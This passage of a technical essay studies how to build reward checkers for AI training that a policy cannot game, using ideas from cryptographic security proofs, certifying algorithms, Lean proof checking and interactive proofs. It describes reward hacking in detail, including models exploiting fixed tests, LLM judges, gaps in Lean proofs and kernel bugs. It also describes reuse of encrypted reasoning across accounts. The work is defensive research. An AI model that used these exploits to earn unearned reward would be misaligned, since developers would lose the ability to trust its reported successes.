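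This checker can still fail if the developer forgets to require factors greater than one, because the policy can then return the number itself and 1. The developer also has to keep the numbers small enough for the policy to factor some of them. At the sizes cryptographers use, an honest policy would earn almost no reward, so training would have little to reinforce.

For a formal proof, the developer states a theorem in a formal language and the policy tries to prove it. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, then accepts or rejects the proof. If that program has no bugs, any proof it accepts is valid, however clever the policy. The check needs neither a secret nor a hard distribution. It can still fail in the game, because T means "proves what the developer had in mind" and V tests only what the developer wrote down. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some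 thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to the theorem's phrasing, and that checking the phrasing often takes a human expert.

*Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes an extreme case in which the designer of an operating system wanted to prove a formula that he believed meant the system leaked no information. The formula was a theorem of set theory that held for any function, so proving it would have shown nothing about the system. A policy rewarded for proving it would still have received the full reward. A policy that also writes the formal statement can choose an easy instance.

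Unit tests usually fail as reward checkers because their inputs aren't secret. The sorting policy from the start of the report could read its twenty test lists. Hiding the file helps, but if every episode reuses the same lists, training can gradually fit the program to the outputs that score well. A better checker would draw new random lists for each submission and test whether each output is a sorted rearrangement of the input. A program that fails on a fraction δ of random lists then passes all k tests with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ. With 1,000 tests, a program that fails on 1% of lists has about a one in 23,000 chance of passing, but one that fails on one list in a million passes 99.9% of the time.

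Fresh randomness therefore gives a guarantee, again without a hardness assumption, but only against faults that are common on the inputs the checker draws. No reduction rules out rare faults, because leaving one in a program does not require solving a hard problem and is often less work than removing it. Sorting is also unusually easy to check, because a short program can recognise a correct output. For most software, the developer has neither such a program nor a good way to draw realistic inputs.

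When a judge scores research plans from 0 to 10, the first problem is T, because nobody can say precisely which plans are good, and so nobody can state the theorem. If the developer defined a good plan as one that the judge scores highly, the theorem would be true but empty, like the formula about the operating system. A security game is the kind of robust formulation that Wentworth said alignment research lacks.

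Even with a definition of T, the other ingredients would be missing. Little about a judge remains secret if it stays the same throughout training and the policy receives millions of its scores. The instances are whatever questions the developer wants to answer, not questions chosen because bad answers to them are hard to pass off as good. There is also no known X. No one has shown that writing a persuasive plan that would not work solves any hard problem, and it may well be easier than writing a plan that would work.

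### Attacks that go around the proof

Even a correct theorem protects only against the attacks its game allows. In the login scheme, users send their passwords over the network, so anyone listening can copy one and log in. The theorem is still true, because its game lets the attacker steal a file and trick users but not listen to the network.

Gutmann (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, argues that the designer picks whatever abstract model suits the proof, and then an attacker who "doesn't even know that the model exists" bypasses it. In 2023, for example, researchers published Terrapin, an attack on the SSH protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. It let someone on the network delete messages from the start of a connection without either side noticing, although proofs from 2016 had concluded that such attacks were impossible.

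Green's post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies send a model's hidden reasoning to customers' applications in encrypted form, and the applications return it on the next turn. The protection against tampering worked, since the servers rejected the data whenever Green altered it, but it did not stop him from reusing old, unaltered blocks in new conversations, even under a different account. In one test, a model in a second account produced a social security number that it could only have got from a block created in the first. Green could not do much damage this way.

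Security proofs also have weaknesses. Many replace a real component with an ideal one, such as by assuming that the outputs of a hash function (which computes short fingerprints of data) are perfectly random. Green warns in *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* that such ideal models sometimes make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. Some proofs are also wrong. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that AI models found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme.

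A login server exposes little to an attacker. It reads one string, applies one function f and makes one comparison. Everything the attacker types has to pass through f, and the proof covers every possible string. Other attacks have to come through channels such as the network, the users or faults in the code, and engineers can look for those and close them one at a time.

A judge that reads a research plan can be exploited in many ways. Its score may depend on the plan's length, tone, order of arguments, citations and claims that the judge cannot check, all of which the policy controls. If the developer stops the judge from rewarding confident prose, the policy can still cite impressive results that do not exist. A cryptographer who has finished a proof still worries about exceptions that it doesn't cover, such as implementation flaws and wrong models. Open-ended tasks have no such proof,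 so nearly everything the policy does is uncovered.

### Proxy rewards that no policy can exploit

Instead of proving that one checker is safe, one could ask which rewards would be safe to optimise in general. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, did this for proxy rewards, meaning rewards that stand in for what the developer really wants. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

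J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no two policies get opposite rankings in this way, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true result worse.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who gives one point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks one clean room above two.

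Unhackability is a stronger condition than ungameability, which concerns only the highest available reward. Under the attic-only proxy, a robot that cleans the whole house earns one point, and no strategy earns more. The environment is therefore ungameable, even though a robot that cleans only the attic also earns one point.

The safe proxy in this example stops being safe if the robot may flip coins. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic when a coin lands heads, averages half a point on the proxy and one and a half points for the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic gets one point on the proxy and one for the owner, so the worse robot now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is normal. If a set of policies has "volume", meaning it contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities, two rewards can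 be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant.

The proof is short if policies may flip a coin at the start and then stick to the result. Suppose the proxy and true rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They share a best policy and a worst policy. Let M(λ) be the mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, so both rewards rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any policy π earns the same proxy reward as some mixture M(α) and the same true reward as some mixture M(β). If α were smaller than β, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which unhackability forbids. The case where α is larger is similar. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

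The result still holds when the set is narrowed to policies that score close to the maximum, or to those that act almost without randomness. It does not hold for finite sets of policies. For these, the same paper proves that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks some policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line.

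A neural network of fixed size, with weights stored to fixed precision, can represent only finitely many policies. The impossibility result no longer applies if we count only those policies, but this is of little practical use to the developer. The existence proof starts from the true reward and alters it step by step until two policies that used to differ are tied, and a developer who had the true reward would not need a proxy. The guarantee also depends on which policies are in the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a reward unhackable relative to just two policies, the trained one and a reference, so the guarantee does not extend to a third.

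The set also grows with the policy's abilities. If the cleaning robot can't randomize its choices and its battery lasts for only one room, even the attic-only proxy is unhackable, because the owner values every room equally. With a battery that lasts for two rooms, the robot can clean the bedroom and the kitchen, which the proxy ranks below cleaning the attic alone.

Cryptographers limit the attacker's computation rather than the number of policies. Skalse and colleagues count every function from situations to actions as a policy, including a giant table that lists, for each value stored on the login server, a string that opens the account. Because that table exists, the server would fail their test. A cryptographer can still consider the server secure because nobody can compute the table within the attacker's budget. A small network could still have one particular password written into its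 weights, so the server draws passwords at random and keeps them secret. Counting only computationally bounded policies thus allows a checker to be safe even though ways to cheat it exist. A hardness assumption can help a checker only in this way.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers bounded policies but does not rely on a hard problem. It defines the most that a proxy overestimates any policy a given budget allows, which is close to the gaming gap. If the proxy's error at distance d from the starting policy is at most ε(d), and the budget lets training move the policy at most a distance D, then the overestimate is at most ε(D). The paper leaves ε to be determined experimentally for a real evaluator. This is a serious gap for a developer, because an experiment on the outputs of today's policy may miss errors that a stronger policy will find.

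Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. The mere possibility of such a policy makes the proxy hackable, though training is very unlikely to produce it. They suggest ignoring cases where the proxy and the true reward move in opposite directions but the true reward changes by less than some threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell whether the resulting policy does good or harm just from knowing that a reward is hackable. The theorem therefore rules out finding a simplified reward that is safe for every policy and then optimising it without limit, but it does not prove that reward hacking is inevitable. Skalse and colleagues advise restricting the policies or the amount of optimisation.

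### Ciphers that nobody has proved secure

A reduction replaces trust in a system with trust in an assumption. The login server is as safe as f is hard to invert, and nobody has proved that any function is one-way. AES, which protects most of the world's encrypted data, does not even have a reduction to an older, better-known problem. People trust it because attempts to break it have failed.

Christiano saw "basically no question" that good ciphers are easier to recognise than to design, and that attacks are easier to recognise than to invent. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wei Dai guessed in reply that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort of learning to recognise a good cipher. He was counting all the years cryptographers spent discovering what they had to defend against, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message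 affect the encrypted result. Dai added that people still cannot really recognise a good cipher, because they do not know every possible attack and cannot prove AES secure. If they ever learned to recognise one, he suggested, finding it would be trivial next to the work that came before.

Even if Dai's ratio is about right, he and Christiano could both be correct, because they may be counting different work. Checking a new cipher against the attacks in textbooks may well take less work than inventing it, but writing those textbooks also took work, and nobody has written the equivalent for research plans.

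One reply to Dai is that decades of public attack can provide confidence without a proof. Schneier goes further in *Schneier's Law*. He writes that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. It is harder to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way to show that an algorithm is that strong is to have the best cryptographers spend years analyzing it. He cites Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everybody with a little knowledge of deciphering believes he can build a cipher that no one else can read.

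How much confidence to place in a system that has survived attack depends on who attacked it and for how long. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), Schneier imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. A fourth bridge has stood for a month, but that would not persuade a sensible person to drive across it.

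AES has a much better record. It has been a standard since 2001 and encrypts data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used an AI model to improve the attack on a seven-round version. By Green's account, this was a modest gain on work from 2013, and the attack still needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the secret key. The same model did far more damage to HAWK, a newer signature scheme that was well on its way to becoming a standard. HAWK had survived the attacks people had tried, but the model roughly halved its bits of security by combining tools that cryptographers already knew.

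A developer could ask people and AI systems to attack a reward checker before training begins. For some checkers, if no attack succeeded, that would be good evidence that the checker is hard to fool. Anyone who gets a broken program past the sorting tests can prove it by showing a list that the program fails to sort. An attack that recovers a cipher's key is just as easy to confirm. But an attacker who gets a high score for a bad plan from a judge of research plans still has to convince the developer that the plan is bad. If they cannot agree on that, a year without a known successful attack may only mean that nobody recognised one.

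There is also little time to test a reward checker. AES has stayed the same for 25 years while its attackers improved, but a developer who replaces the judge or rewrites the tests has a new checker that nobody has attacked yet. Cryptographers face the same problem whenever they design a new protocol, and this is where a reduction helps them most. It can show that breaking the new protocol is at least as hard as solving a problem that people have attacked since the 1970s. A new reward checker without a reduction has no such history behind it, and its first determined attacker may be the policy in training.

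## Tasks whose answers come with a cheap certificate

A new reward checker usually has no reduction to support it and no long record of failed attacks. For some tasks it needs neither, because only correct answers can pass. A stronger policy then has no more to exploit than a weaker one, and the developer can keep the same small checker throughout training. This is the main argument for training mostly on such tasks, although many jobs people want AI to do don't obviously qualify.

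### False answers that have no certificate

Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The right answer is 21. A checker that only tests whether the answer divides both numbers would also accept 7. To prevent this, the developer can require two more whole numbers, s and t, such that

s × 1,071 + t × 462 = the answer.

For 21, the policy can return s = −3 and t = 7, because −3,213 + 3,234 = 21. No integers s and t work for 7, because 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, so it divides every sum 1,071s + 462t, and it does not divide 7. The checker does a few lines of arithmetic, and a policy cannot get a wrong answer past it, however much computing power it has.

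This check is statistically sound, whereas the login server in the previous section is only as safe as its one-way function. The gaming gap for the divisor task is zero for every budget B, even an unlimited one.

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence with every answer that the answer is correct. Producing this evidence often takes little extra computation. For instance, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor g of a and b can also yield integers s and t with sa + tb = g if it tracks a few more values at each step.

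### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

A checker that can make random choices sometimes needs no certificate. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two square matrices (grids of numbers). The policy receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The checker then does the following.

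1. Draw a random list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r. Reject C if Cr differs from A(Br).
4. Repeat with fresh random lists, k times in all, and accept C only if every comparison agrees.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d × rⱼ plus a sum s that depends only on the other coin flips. Once those flips are fixed, the entry is s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These two differ, so at most one is zero. Each round therefore catches the error with probability at least one half, and a wrong C passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

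To illustrate the bound, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the policy returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides of the comparison are (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the two sides are (22, 50) and (22, 51), so the checker detects it. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

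The check is faster than recomputing the product because it never multiplies A by B. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² multiplications. One round of checking multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at 10⁸ multiplications each, so forty rounds take 1.2 × 10¹⁰. That is about one eightieth of the work, and the error probability is below one in a trillion. The number of rounds a training run needs depends on how many attempts the policy gets.

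The guarantee holds against a policy of any strength, but only if the policy commits to C before the checker draws r. If a developer reuses the same r in every episode and the policy learns it, the policy can compute A(Br), write that list into a column of C where r has a 1, and fill the rest of C with zeros. This C passes the comparison even though almost every entry is wrong. Ordinary software also generates its random bits with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret into a long string that looks random. Trusting the generator is a mild hardness assumption. A checker that allows for rounding by tolerating small differences between the two sides also tolerates small errors in C.

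### Turning a bare answer into evidence

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this kind of check in 1989 and called it program checking. Their checker receives a program P, an input x and P's answer, and it may run P on other inputs before deciding. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If P's answer on x is wrong, it must reject with at least that probability. Excluding the time spent running P, the checker must also be faster than any known program for the problem, so it cannot just solve the problem itself. Ordinary testing gives evidence about how a program usually behaves, whereas a program checker assesses a single answer, as a reward checker must.

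A puzzle from GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) shows why running P again can help. A delivery rider has a map with six stops and eight roads and wants a route that visits each stop exactly once. A list of the stops in order would be a certificate, but suppose P outputs only yes or no. After a yes, the checker can erase one road and run P on the smaller map. If P still outputs yes, the road stays erased. Otherwise, the checker puts it back. If P is correct, exactly five roads remain after the checker has tried all eight, and they form a route. If the first yes was false, the map contains no route, so the remaining roads fail the final inspection.

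Blum and Kannan assume that P is a fixed program, whose answers do not depend on earlier questions. A policy may remember earlier questions and coordinate its answers. Coordinated answers can't fool the rider's checker because it inspects the roads at the end, but other program checkers work only if P is fixed.

Satisfiability, a central problem in NP, asks whether some way of setting a formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. If the answer is yes, a satisfying assignment proves it. The assignment takes one bit per variable, and the checker only has to substitute it into the formula. This check can't confirm a no answer, because a proof that no assignment works has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables. The shortest such proof may be enormous.

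In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to study whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. It is possible up to n = 7,824, and a colouring that proves it fits in 978 bytes. The solver's proof that it is impossible for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. Somebody may find a shorter proof, but most researchers doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short one.

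For some problems, both yes and no answers can come with evidence that is easy to check. One example is deciding whether a class can be split into two teams with no pair of rivals on the same team. A program can show that a split exists by listing the teams. To show that none exists, it can list an odd number of pupils who form a ring, each a rival of the next, because teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number.

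A developer should therefore reward evidence, never an unsupported claim that no solution exists. If the checker rewards "unsatisfiable" whenever its own solver finds no solution within a minute, the policy can earn reward by giving that answer for hard formulas that do have solutions. Requiring a proof prevents this, but some correct answers then earn nothing because their proofs are too long to write down. Losing those successes in training is usually a smaller problem than rewarding false answers.

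### Lean as a reward checker

Mathematical proofs are the most ambitious certificates now in use. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant, an author writes a formal statement and its proof in a programming language with many shortcuts, such as commands that search for routine steps. Lean expands the proof to make every step explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks the result against the rules of logic. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* puts the kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code. The policy and its search tools don't need to be reliable, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it.

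Several groups use Lean to compute rewards. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) rewards a model based on whether its proof compiles. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also scores individual steps, and treats every step after the first error as a failure. Step rewards give the policy more to learn from, but they weaken the guarantee, because a valid step may not help complete the proof.

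Two formal proofs from 2026 show that a checker can be far weaker than the prover and still let people trust a proof without reading it. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent kernel accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had worked on it for 41 days, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of Claude agents that wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995.

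Claude then proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix much as the determinant is, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. No circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent using a number of operations polynomial in the matrix's size. Claude's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines. Aaronson considers this far more certification than a journal would normally demand.

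OpenAI's paper also covers circuits that approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy, but its Lean code, as 凤凰网 notes, covers only circuits that compute it exactly. A Lean check verifies only the particular formal statement it is given, so a reward checker would have certified only the result about exact computation.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Even when the kernel works correctly, a policy can get a bad proof accepted if the software around the kernel reports success too readily. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a Lean proof, and Lean treats the missing step as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Evaluation scripts commonly compile the file and search its text for "sorry".

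In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used such a script to steer a tree search, which tries many partial plans and spends more effort on those that score well. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof. One of their three models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced proofs with gaps that the script did not detect because of a known bug in Lean. With these proofs excluded, the model's score on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems, fell from 44 to 25 with tree search and from 18 to 10 with plain sampling, at 128 attempts per problem.

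The bad proofs made up about 43% of the total with tree search and 44% without it, so at that budget the search seems to have found more proofs of both kinds rather than favouring bad ones. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, but in reinforcement learning each of those 19 false successes would have made the next one more likely. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the other two models, which suggests that whether a model produces them depends on what it has already learned.

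Listing the axioms also exposes proofs that assume too much. The package *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, Lean's public registry, advertises a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP with no gaps but two added axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite result. The question remains open. A proof with added axioms shows only that the conclusion follows from them, which establishes little if they are false or as hard to prove as the conclusion.

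### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious, because it can give every false statement a certificate. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the "disproof" to an error in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. Three days after Kumar published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

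Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the false proof. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a separate bug in Nanoda. Adding a second kernel therefore differs from adding another round to Freivalds's check. Each round uses coin flips that the policy could not have known when it chose C, so the probability that a wrong C passes shrinks with every round. A kernel's bugs do not change between runs, so one file can exploit a bug in each kernel.

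AI systems are also good at finding such bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different kernel flaw, which Lean's developers fixed three days before Kumar published his disproof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as checked. The flaw that allowed this was in a text-handling routine outside the kernel, and the security firm had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

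Lean's developers now recommend treating unreviewed AI proofs as possible attacks. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a tool for this called comparator. A developer writes the statement in a trusted file, and the policy submits a proof in another. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submitted code can do, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and every definition behind it match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that one or more kernels accept the proof.

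Comparator would have caught the hidden gaps in DeepSeek's proofs, but it did not stop the Collatz bug. Lean now ships with two kernels that have formal correctness proofs, and the Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests checkers on invalid proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference, the remaining assumptions include that the sandbox is secure, that Lean's logic is consistent, and that no bug affects every kernel in use.

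In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max, a formal-methods researcher, predicts that within a year somebody will post an AI-generated proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, bets against it. Both expect models to cheat. Max argues that reinforcement learning reliably produces cheating and that nobody can be confident of having found every bug. Thomas replies that tricks tend to be brittle and that experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code.

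Thomas's argument is good for famous theorems, which attract expert scrutiny. It applies poorly to training, where a policy may submit millions of proofs and be rewarded long before anyone looks at them. A developer can store the accepted proofs and recheck them later with improved kernels, but by then training will have reinforced any trick they contain.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the developer meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections, which contained about 10,000 problems, with some counted more than once. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, such as a theorem with a counterexample or with assumptions that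 contradict each other.

Many of the warnings come from conventions that are harmless to anyone who knows them. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else.

A formal statement that is false by mistake does little damage in a training set. It has no proof, so every policy scores zero on it, and the developer wastes compute but doesn't reward bad work. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in one popular collection. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 flawed problems, neither model solved any. After the problems were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two.

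Statements that are too easy do more harm. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a policy can earn the reward with a proof of a line or two. A missing condition can also make a statement too easy. Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid for the formal version, so a better kernel would not have caught the problem.

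AI reviewers do not yet check translations reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between informal problems and their translations in a test set chosen for known errors. It caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it flagged were real. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, several rounds of AI self-review missed three wrong statements, which a person later disproved with counterexamples. The agent had repeatedly failed to finish the proofs and had responded with increasingly drastic rewrites. The project now recommends rechecking a statement whenever its proof stays stuck.

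The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its formal statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. A developer who has a model translate a hundred thousand textbook exercises has no such assurance that any given translation is correct. For software, the statement is a specification, which raises difficulties of its own.

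Still, reviewing statements is easier than reviewing proofs. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and experts can review it before training starts, when the policy has had no chance to learn what gets past them. The checker can then score any number of attempts to prove a vetted statement, so an hour of expert review covers far more attempts than an hour spent grading them directly.

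## Interactive proofs that let a weak checker verify a stronger model

The policy hands over a certificate only once, and some true answers seem to have no short certificate. The solver's proof that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured as required, for example, took up about 200 terabytes. In the mid-1980s computer scientists found that a checker can confirm far more by asking the prover randomly chosen questions. Such an exchange, called an interactive proof, can establish claims that most researchers believe lie outside NP, though the checker has a small chance of accepting a false claim.

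Reward checkers often depend on human judgment, though, and classical interactive proofs fail in that case. Until recently, the main remedy was to add a second AI model that argues for the truth. Two papers from 2026 remove the need for this second model on a restricted class of tasks.

### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check lets a checker confirm the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs. Take the formula "(x and y) or z", and suppose the policy claims that exactly five of the eight ways to set the variables make it true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace the formula with the polynomial

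f(x, y, z) = xy + z − xyz,

which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The claim is now that f adds up to 5 over the eight inputs. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they add or subtract multiples of 101 until each result lies between 0 and 100. They can then evaluate f at values other than 0 and 1, which the checker needs in order to catch a lie.

1. The policy sums f over y and z, leaves x free, and sends g₁(x) = x + 2. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 3 = 5 and draws a random value for x, say 10. Since g₁(10) = 12, the policy now has to show that f(10, y, z) sums to 12.
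2. The policy sums over z alone and sends g₂(y) = 10y + 1. The checker confirms that 1 + 11 = 12 and draws y = 7, which gives g₂(7) = 71.
3. The policy sends g₃(z) = 70 − 69z. The checker confirms that 70 + 1 = 71 and draws z = 2, which gives −68, or 33 modulo 101.
4. The checker computes f(10, 7, 2) itself. It gets 70 + 2 − 140 = −68, again 33, and accepts.

Now suppose the policy claims 6. Its first message must be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it cannot send the true line, x + 2, and might send 2x + 2 instead. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at x = 0. If the checker draws 10, the policy starts the next round claiming a sum of 22 when the true sum is 12. The checker accepts a false claim only if, in one of the three rounds, it draws a value where the line sent and the true line meet. The probability of this is at most 3/101, or about 3%. With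 m variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the soundness error is at most md/p. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) notes that a 128-bit prime makes this error negligible.

The checker must not skip the last step, evaluating the polynomial itself. In an example from MIT, a cheating prover passes every earlier comparison and fails only at this step. The checker must also draw each value after the policy has sent its message. A policy that knew x would be 10 could send 86x + 61. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 6, but its value at 10 is the correct one, 12, so the policy could answer honestly from then on.

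A count of five doesn't need a protocol, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and the checker still needs only 100 rounds and a prime larger than any possible count. A policy can show that a formula has no satisfying assignment by proving that the count is zero, even though that answer may have no short certificate. But the policy has to compute the sums. With one variable for each number in the colouring problem, the first sum would have 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms, so no policy could compute its messages, even though the exchange would be short.

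### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems whose yes answers a polynomial-time checker can confirm by questioning one prover. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove, without any hardness assumption, that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

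Shamir's protocol is hard to use for training because its honest prover may need exponentially more time than the computation whose result it proves. A doubly-efficient interactive proof keeps the honest prover's time polynomial in the length of the original computation, while the checker does far less work than that. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum built one from sum-check in 2008 for computations with few sequential steps. A trained model could plausibly act as the prover in such a protocol.

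### Human judgment as an oracle

In the last step of sum-check, the checker needs the value of f at a random point. It can calculate this from a formula, but many tasks don't have one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and only human judgment determines whether a passage is correct. Paying an expert to read a whole contract for each training label would cost far too much.

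Complexity theorists model the expert as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but does not reveal how it works. The task becomes a computation that queries the oracle and combines its answers. For example, a program might ask the expert whether each clause of a contract is acceptable, then use the answers to judge the whole contract.

The last step of sum-check then fails, because the expert can answer a question encoded in zeros and ones, but 10, 7 and 2 don't encode a question. A theorem relativises if it holds for every oracle that the prover and checker might share. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, since, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it is false for some oracles. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that an interactive proof has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

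No protocol can solve the problem for every computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why, using a computation whose output depends on the answer to every one of many questions. For example, if the task is to decide whether a contract has an odd number of acceptable clauses, a checker that has verified 9,999 of 10,000 judgments may still not know the result. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that efficient checking remains impossible even if the checker only has to withstand provers with limited computing power. A hardness assumption doesn't help because the checker lacks information about the judgments.

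### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting that information from a second model. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

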